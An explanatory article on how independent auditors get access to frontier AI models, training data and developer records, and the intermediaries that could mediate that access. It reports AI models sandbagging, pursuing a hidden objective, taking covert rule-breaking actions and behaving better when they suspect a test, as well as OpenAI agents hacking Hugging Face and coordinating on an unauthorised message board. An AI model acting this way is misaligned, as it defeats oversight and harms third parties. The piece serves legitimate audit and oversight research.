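# Mediated access to AI models and training data for independent auditors

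## What is mediated access, and why might AI auditors need it?

Mediated access is an arrangement in which a third body, called an access intermediary, stands between the holder of confidential material and an outsider with a reason to examine it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the holder is usually the developer, the company that builds a model and keeps its inner workings, training data and records. The outsider is an independent auditor, a person or organisation that tests the model or checks the developer's claims about it. The intermediary may check that the auditor has permission, arrange the access, keep a record of it, or do all three.

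When developers of the most capable ("frontier") models give auditors confidential access today, they usually do so directly, under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors need such access. A company's published test results seldom include the exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or left out bad results. A developer may also keep a dangerous system for its own staff, or offer chosen customers a version with fewer guardrails, and an auditor can't discover either by testing the public product.

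Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an unresolved tug-of-war between auditors who want more access and companies that cite trade secrets and privacy. They note that even letting outsiders question a model carries some risk, because outsiders can use the answers to work out how the model is built, extract pieces of its training data or train a rival. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Access can also affect the privacy of users and other members of the public. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of an auditor who might need applicants' personal data to test a loan recommendation system for discrimination.

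*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. That fear may well be sincere, but developers also have an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet. An outsider who cannot see the withheld material has no good way to tell whether it contains trade secrets or is merely embarrassing. This is probably the best reason to have a third party mediate.

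Other industries face the same conflict. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share confidential material, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk to confidentiality than auditors do, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

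### How far into a model an auditor can see

A model's internals include its weights, the numbers it learned in training; its activations, the values it computes while it runs; and its gradients, which measure how its output would respond to small changes. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. Auditors sort access to the model itself into three levels, and an example shows what each adds.

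Suppose a new model scores badly on a test of hacking skill, but an auditor suspects it could do much better. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model has a capability that it does not show in testing. A developer could train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety check, or could cause sandbagging by accident through a clumsy attempt to remove the skill.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The auditor can reword the questions, offer encouragement, or compare the wrong answers with those of a weaker model. None of this settles whether the model could have answered correctly, because a wrong answer looks much the same either way. There are also far too many possible inputs to try them all.

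Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, often the probability it assigned to each possible next word. An auditor could then see, for example, that the right answer was a close second every time the model answered wrongly, a clue that the wrong answers alone would not give.

White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model's internals. The auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of deception in the activations. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a few correctly solved hacking problems. A jump in the score after very little training suggests that the model already had the skill.

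Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried roughly this exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team, acting as the auditor, had to identify the underperforming ones. Prompting the models and reading their output failed to expose those that had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. Probes did better, but they also flagged harmless models that the first team had given odd habits, such as using double negatives. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Deeper access therefore gave the auditing team better evidence, but not a reliable way to tell the two apart. The test was harsh because the first team could train its models to fool the second,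 and a model that came to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

Auditors may also need information that access to the model itself doesn't provide. In the hacking example, the auditor would want to know whether the training data contained hacking manuals, whether the developer tried to train the skill away, and what the developer's own tests found. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, and include source code and documentation in it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call it "model information" in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For training data, they describe a range from a list of excluded topics, through the share of the data that touches on dangerous subjects, to controlled searches of the datasets. They combine model access and model information into three overall levels, AL1 to AL3, and treat time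 separately, because three days of white-box access may be worth less than a month of black-box access.

The box terms are convenient, but papers define them differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access and reserve the power to change the mathematical goal of the training for white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an accident, uses "grey-box" to mean that an investigator has the logs, prompts and records of a system in use, but neither the weights nor the training data. A contract or law that promised an auditor only "grey-box access" would leave much open to dispute, so it would be better to list what the auditor may see and do.

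The more an auditor can see, the greater the risk to the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. An auditor's notes on how to get around the model's safeguards would also help malicious users do the same. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless judge that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain these risks. The oldest technical safeguard is to let people use a model without giving them a copy.

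### Structured access

This is usually called structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, introduced it as an emerging way to release AI systems safely and gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an early example. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, and approved users reached it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI set rules on what they could use the model for, and could monitor for violations and revoke access.

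Shevlane starts from the observation that a trained model is both a file, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use remotely. Publishing a model's weights gives people the file. They can then retrain the model to remove its safety features or give it to someone else, and the developer can never take it back. Structured access lets people use the model in certain ways while the developer keeps the file. The developer therefore needs controls on how people use the model, as well as controls that stop them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits.

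Publishing only part of the file does not achieve the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, and released it without the final piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a working version. Shevlane concludes that, for this kind of technical knowledge, no level of disclosure permits the good uses while ruling out the bad.

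Published weights give auditors white-box access without anyone's permission, but they do not come with the training data or the developer's records. Structured access is meant for models whose developers will not publish the weights. Shevlane was mainly concerned with customers, but suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the private model before returning the results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* reports interviews with AI researchers, whose access needs varied greatly by research area, and recommends a special "research API". Casper and colleagues describe the most extensive form, which they call de facto white-box access. It lets the auditor run any analysis on the model's internals remotely, but not copy the weights. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface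 that is both this flexible and fully secure.

Under all of these arrangements, the developer still decides who gets access. Shevlane considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and replied that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules for access. The chapter also raises the idea of a powerful access intermediary, a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities.

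### Four jobs for an intermediary

"Intermediary" covers several different jobs, and proposals for AI audits are easier to compare when one keeps them apart.

Someone has to decide who qualifies for access. *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, considers this question for researchers who want data from social media companies. An intermediary could accredit researchers based on their institution, their record of handling data and their past conduct. It could also vet each proposal for its subject, methods and risk of misuse. NTIA also thinks some vetting must come before access to sensitive parts of an AI system.

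The intermediary may also have to obtain permission for the auditor, or only check that the auditor has it. If the law or a standing agreement already entitles the auditor to see something, the intermediary confirms that the request is covered. Otherwise, as is normal for AI, it has to ask the developer, who can refuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need developers' permission to assess risks, and that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who do it anyway may lose their accounts or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection against these consequences.

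The intermediary's third job is to provide access securely. It might host the material, run the auditor's analysis or connect the auditor to the developer's servers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that does much of this. A researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer but learns nothing else about the system. This makes approving a question less risky for the owner, but in every use up to the time of the article, the owner could still refuse any question.

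The last job is to keep records and hear disputes. A log of who connected, which files they opened and what they ran protects the developer against a careless auditor and the auditor against a false accusation. Disputes are likely because it is often unclear what a request would give away. Casper and colleagues mention that a small subset of a model's weights is probably harmless to share, whereas certain products of weights and activations could let someone rebuild the model's parameters. They want a process in which developers can object to a particular request and get a ruling. Auditors need one too, because the alternative is to go to court, where the company can nearly always afford more lawyers. Under the scheme in Ofcom's full report, a company that turned down an accredited researcher would have to explain its refusal in detail, and the researcher could appeal to the intermediary,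 which might suggest a different form of access.

One body need not do all four. Ofcom sketches three designs, each giving the intermediary a larger role than the last. In the first, the intermediary accredits researchers and provides the point of access, while the companies hold the data and offer much the same material to everyone. In the second, researchers ask the intermediary for particular datasets, including private ones, and it works through the requests with the company, which still hosts the data. In the third, the intermediary runs the access service and may also store the data. Ofcom also suggests splitting the duties between a technical body and a governance body, partly because it doubts that any existing authority has all the necessary skills.

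OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* gives another reason to split them. Suppose an audit needs data from a hospital and a bank. Both must trust the intermediary, which has to understand medicine and banking well enough to know what would be improper. An organisation with that much expertise probably works in one of those industries and so has interests of its own. The problem grows with every party added, and seems likely to be bad in frontier AI, where many of the experts work for the developers. OpenMined proposes running the analysis securely on hardware and software that all the parties can check, with each owner able to veto the use of its own material. This removes the need to trust an organisation with the secrets, but an owner can still block a request it simply dislikes.

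### Two older models

Two kinds of intermediary have done some of these jobs for years in other fields. Financial consent intermediaries pass a customer's data from one institution to another, such as from a bank to a lender, when the customer agrees. In India, licensed companies called account aggregators do this and cannot read the data. Trusted research environments are secure computing facilities where approved researchers analyse sensitive data that they may not take away. The US government's statistical research data centres work this way. According to OpenMined, a researcher there writes an analysis on a secure computer and leaves without the results, which staff send on only after a review.

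They differ because their users need different things. A lender deciding on a loan needs the bank statement itself, so the intermediary transfers the data, and its main task is to check that the customer gave permission for this recipient and this purpose. It cannot control what the recipient does with the data afterward. A researcher studying the health or earnings of a population needs only the totals, so the research environment can keep the data where it is and focus on vetting researchers and checking the results they take out.

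## How much access does an audit need?

Anyone arranging access for an auditor first has to know what the auditor needs to see. An auditor can settle some questions about a model from its answers alone, but others require access to its internals, its training data or the developer's files. Each additional kind of access burdens the developer, so researchers have tried to find the minimum that each kind of audit needs, at first mostly through argument and interviews and more recently through experiments.

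### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors will probably miss a dangerous behaviour that few inputs bring out. The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a ten-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an auditor has about 10⁴⁷ phrases to try.

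White-box access lets the auditor use gradients, rather than guesswork, to find which small changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely. A program can make these changes one at a time until the input gets past the model's safeguards. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which sometimes brings out abilities that prompting missed. Documents about the training data and the developer's own tests help the auditor identify likely weak spots.

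Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this argument fairly directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model with the hidden objective of pleasing the automated grader used in training, even where the grader's preferences were plainly mistaken. Four teams who didn't know the objective then looked for it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found it, and the team with only API access did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team tried without it. The successful teams all had both weights and data, so the comparison can't show how much each helped. Goyal and colleagues cite this study and another by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, which found that deception detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than black-box ones.

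A few years ago, many evaluators worked without access to model internals. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models relied on an API alone, but none of the 19 on alignment (getting models to do what people want) or the 25 on interpretability (working out what happens inside models) did. The interviewees thought that evaluators could still learn a lot by questioning a model, but that this might not last as models became more capable. One was fairly confident that no interpretability method was yet good enough to support firm claims about safety.

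Eight of the 12 complained that developers told them too little about the models they were studying. In one case, a researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed a particular kind of training, and then learned from several credible sources that the developer hadn't used it. A paragraph of documentation would have prevented that mistake, while white-box access might not have.

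### Levels of access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels to supply a definition. They divide information into four kinds: the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. Each level includes everything in the one before.

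| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers before release; earlier versions, and versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines; direct access to the filters |
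| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data and topics left out; the model's standing instructions and tools; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Tool configurations and settings; detailed test methods | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
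| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | The largest jumps, or a release that depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives an auditor far more access than the public has. An auditor at this level can question a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and so can tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or only refuses to use it. AL1 also allows a generous amount of time by current standards. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

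The levels reflect what developers already do more than what audits need. Charnock and colleagues based them on published practice, expert discussions and the Code's wording. AL1 roughly matches common practice as of January 2026, and AL2 matches the most access any developer had offered. AL3 goes further, since they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1 because no developer appeared to have disclosed more. An auditor can use the levels to judge whether an offer is less than developers already give, but not whether it is enough for the audit.

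Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. An auditor with black-box access would struggle to find some backdoors even with the whole training dataset. But they think one kind of access can partly make up for limits on another. For instance, word probabilities let an auditor reach the same statistical confidence from fewer answers, which helps when the deadline is short. If such substitutions work well, a developer who refuses one kind of access could offer another. Until recently there was little evidence on how well they work.

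### Can more data make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues (November 2026) measured this by simulating auditors with different resources. Each simulated auditor was a probe they trained to do one audit task. They varied the probe's access (how much of the audited model it could see), its data (how many of the model's answers it had to work with), and its compute (the size of the probe). A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, so the researchers could reveal the activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

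They trained probes for every combination of the three, 64 times each, and scored them on cases not used in training. They then drew level curves connecting the combinations that scored equally well. If a curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one for the other, and the researchers call the two fungible.

The first task was to measure unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that make yes-or-no decisions, on synthetic data about two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average results, so a model that approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other would have a gap of 0.15. The probe had to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 answers. More answers cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes, and a bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing the internals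 cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

In the second task, a simulated developer cheats. When asked how its model decides one case, it returns the model's response to a different case with the opposite outcome. A lender could do this to make a biased model look fair. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task and scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes or no scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of answers. The model's raw score, the number behind the yes or no, added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and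 keeps traces of which case the model received. Having more than about 100 answers per model hardly helped.

The paper's appendix describes an early version in which the simulated developer picked the most similar case with the opposite answer. These cases tended to be borderline, with raw scores close to zero, and a probe with access to the raw score caught nearly all of the cheating. Hidden layers became useful only after the researchers had the developer choose cases with a matching level of confidence. So the access an auditor needs depends partly on how cleverly the developer cheats, which the auditor can't know beforehand.

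The third task used four real language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, where the number gives the size in billions of parameters. The models had answered simple factual questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and classified each reply as truthful or a lie. With the most transcripts and the reply text alone, the score ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

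The scores below show when data could replace access. Each is an average over the 64 runs with the largest probe.

| Audited model | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 180 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

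On Mistral, an auditor did as well with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities as with 180 transcripts and one hidden layer, a ratio of about 17 to 1. On Gemma, the ratio was about 30 to 1. On Qwen, there was no such ratio, because even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities left the auditor well short of what it achieved with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

This is somewhat encouraging for negotiations between auditors and developers, since more answers reveal no new kind of secret and so seem easy for a developer to grant. But these transcripts came with labels marking which replies were lies, and the researchers had those labels only because their dataset included instructions telling the models when to deceive. A real auditor would have to produce the labels somehow, and wouldn't know in advance whether a new model was more like Mistral or more like Qwen. Running enough queries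 for a statistically significant result could also get expensive for a university lab, according to one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, and Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's usage limits can make such a result impossible.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The hardest lies to detect came when a user who hinted at harmful plans asked multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, and the model picked a different letter from the one it would normally choose. Probes with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing and worse than probes that saw only the text and word probabilities (0.57 and 0.56). Deeper access did help with some other lies. When models falsely denied knowing an answer, it raised the score on Qwen from 0.63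 to 0.87. But more training data slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie whenever the probe could see hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes were learning the features of one kind of lie rather than of lying in general. This is a serious problem for auditors, who will rarely have labelled examples of the deception that worries them most.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers, so they have little in common with a frontier model. The simulated auditor could only read activations. It couldn't fine-tune the model, search the training data or choose its next question based on the last answer. A better method might also score higher with the same access, so each score is a minimum for what that access allows.

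Still, the experiments suggest a way to improve on the access levels. On three of the four models, nearly all the benefit in lie detection came from a single hidden layer. AL2 goes no further than word probabilities, while AL3 includes all the activations, gradients and much else. An auditor looking for lies might do better to ask for the activations of one layer than to push for all of AL3, and the developer would presumably accept that more easily.

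### Models that notice the test

All of these audits rely on the increasingly bad assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research and the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness makes black-box tests for deception unreliable.

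Many models reason in writing before they answer, and in tests several have written that the situation looked like a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited this reasoning in OpenAI's model o3 to see whether these remarks affected its behaviour. When the researchers removed the remarks, the share of cases in which the model took a covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. On the first pair of figures, an ordinary test would have missed nearly half of the covert actions. Repeating this experiment doesn't require access to the model's activations, but it does require editing the model's reasoning while it works, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

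Activations become important when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Anthropic checked its model Mythos Preview for this, using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, and found unwritten suspicion in 6.5% of cases and written suspicion in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that go with such suspicion in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Developers now run their own safety tests with the sort of method that Bucknall and Trager's interviewee considered unready in 2023.

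Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. Under this parity rule, nobody has to settle in advance what an audit requires, but a developer that puts little effort into its own testing would have to give outsiders very little access.

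Apollo carries out this kind of evaluation and would benefit from the access it recommends. The figures for unspoken suspicion also come from a developer studying its own model, and there is no ground truth to check them against. A probe for suspicion may fail in unfamiliar situations, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did. There is a strong case that written reasoning is no longer enough, but a weaker one that activations will fill the gap.

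### Questions about the developer

Some audit questions are more about the company than the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sets out what the public needs to know about AI that developers use internally in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It wants to analyse past incidents inside a company and find out whether training may be hiding signs of something worse, whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

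An auditor with a complete copy of the weights couldn't tell from the weights alone whether anyone would catch a misbehaving agent. That depends on what the staff monitor and how they respond to alarms, so the auditor also needs incident records, details of the monitoring and probably conversations with employees. This is part of the appeal of placing auditors inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. However, auditors may not be free to publish the evidence they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

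An auditor of this kind also needs a large allowance of tokens, the small chunks of text developers use to measure model usage. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but accepts access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This means that the company being assessed also supplies the resources needed for the assessment.

The table below matches common audit questions with the least access that has answered them, or has come closest.

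| Audit question | Least access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Do a model's yes-or-no decisions favour one group? | Black-box, with enough answers | Goyal and colleagues, on small classifiers |
| Did the developer substitute the answer to a different case? | Raw scores if it cheats carelessly, hidden layers if it cheats well | Goyal and colleagues, on small classifiers |
| Is a reply a lie of a familiar kind? | One hidden layer; on some models, word probabilities and many more labelled examples | Goyal and colleagues, on four language models |
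| Is a reply a lie of a new kind? | Unknown; even full activations were unreliable | Goyal and colleagues |
| Is the model hiding a skill? | Fine-tuning, with some false alarms | Taylor and colleagues |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Weights and training data together | Marks and colleagues, in one game |
| Does the model behave better when its reasoning mentions a test? | Its written reasoning and the ability to edit it | Apollo Research, on o3 |
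| Does the model suspect a test without writing so? | Activations | Anthropic's study of its own model, cited by Apollo Research |
| Could the developer's AI agents do serious harm unnoticed? | Incident records and details of monitoring, as well as the model | Inferred from what METR proposes to assess |

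## How do auditors of frontier models get access today?

Auditors who want more access to a frontier model than the public has must still usually negotiate it with the developer, who can refuse. Some developers used to lend auditors a nearly finished model for a short time before its release. In 2026, a few of them began admitting embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside the developer's offices or systems for a period. Some of these auditors have published the terms they accepted, which show fairly precisely what the developer provides and what it still controls.

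### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. For this, an auditor mainly needs access to the model and time to test it.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI named, for example, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government AI safety institutes as outside testers of o3, which it released in 2025. OpenAI gave assessors release candidates and early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some evaluators have had very little time, such as those given a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

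By September 2026, Apollo Research considered it inadequate for outsiders to test only the final version of a model shortly before release, as they often had until recently. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. First, a developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Third, a model may behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested.

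METR had taken a similar approach earlier in the year, in a February and March pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo cites METR's May 2026 risk report for the point about procedures.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An accident at OpenAI led to a different kind of access. OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation of the incident by three outsiders: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the research group Redwood Research.

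The researchers wanted to know what particular agents had done on particular days. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, so more time with a finished model would not have helped them much. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters, they worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' activity. Even if all three researchers came every day, each would have had to read more than 50 logs a day to cover them all, so they presumably relied on samples or software for much of the reading.

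OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. After receiving the company's comments, the researchers revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except what they explicitly identified as excluded. They also praised the access OpenAI gave them.

There is no particular reason to doubt them. Most authors revise a draft when a knowledgeable reader comments on it, and OpenAI's staff knew the systems best. But emphasis and tone matter a lot in an accident report, and the company under investigation suggested these changes. Readers of only the published version can't tell whether the changes made it more accurate or just gentler.

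### Promises and negotiations

The attack drew public attention to the risks of AI agents, and in September the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, with access similar to employees'. They should also be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", as quoted by Reuters. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

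Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments, but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

In the negotiations that followed, the companies were less generous than they had promised to be. According to Radar Digital, both were still seeking strict editorial restrictions on October 5, and some existing contracts barred evaluators from disclosing confidential information without the company's permission. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies' main worry was that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at another company at the same time. The bar on working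 at two companies seems reasonable, though it could make audits harder to staff because there are few experienced evaluators. Having employees watch the teams is more troubling, since an employee may hesitate to be frank with an auditor in front of a colleague.

OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of evaluations. It said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators state publicly when it has made substantial changes. Anthropic said that the evaluators it already works with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new organisations while it sets up the partnership.

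Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a company has more reason to worry about people it doesn't know, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal. It also creates a bad incentive, because an evaluator gains editorial freedom by building a good relationship with the company it evaluates. A new organisation therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in its first reports.

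Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, which shows that even an established evaluator doesn't fully control what it publishes. An evaluator's control over its conclusions is less useful when readers can't see the evidence for them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's own programme followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the 16th, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail. The table combines these sources.

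| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Time and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far; probably a second assessment, on monitoring | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
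| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and the company's written safety arguments | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | How training runs are going, and faults in them | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

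Of the four assessors, Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It is the only one whose announced job is to study the internals of OpenAI's models, which requires deeper access than outside evaluators of closed models usually get. But its staff will do this mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

For the other three, much depends on who decides the scope. OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", based on what each assessment needs. In practice, OpenAI selects the models, the tests and the training run. METR can choose what to look for within the run, and Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. This could distort the results; for example, Transluce wants to know how good OpenAI's internal tests are, and would get too favourable an impression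 if it saw only the best of them.

Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI, on devices and systems the company provides, and may use some of their own tools and tests on the available models. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Keeping the work on OpenAI's machines makes it harder for anyone to take a model or dataset. But OpenAI could in principle see what the assessors search for, and Transluce mentions no rule against this. A developer that knew which weakness an auditor was investigating would have time to prepare its answer.

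OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team in advance, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which is reasonable. It also sets requirements for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which seem meant to address the fear of leaks to rivals raised in the October talks.

The rules for talking to employees are more complicated. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

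Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over the information that auditors go inside to get. And an employee can't report a problem quietly if the assessors have to tell the company first.

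Employees must also feel safe enough to talk. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. The three say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that used to be normal. Their letter gives only one of several versions of these events that were circulating. If the effect they describe is real, an auditor could have every form of access in its contract and still learn less than it would have a few months earlier.

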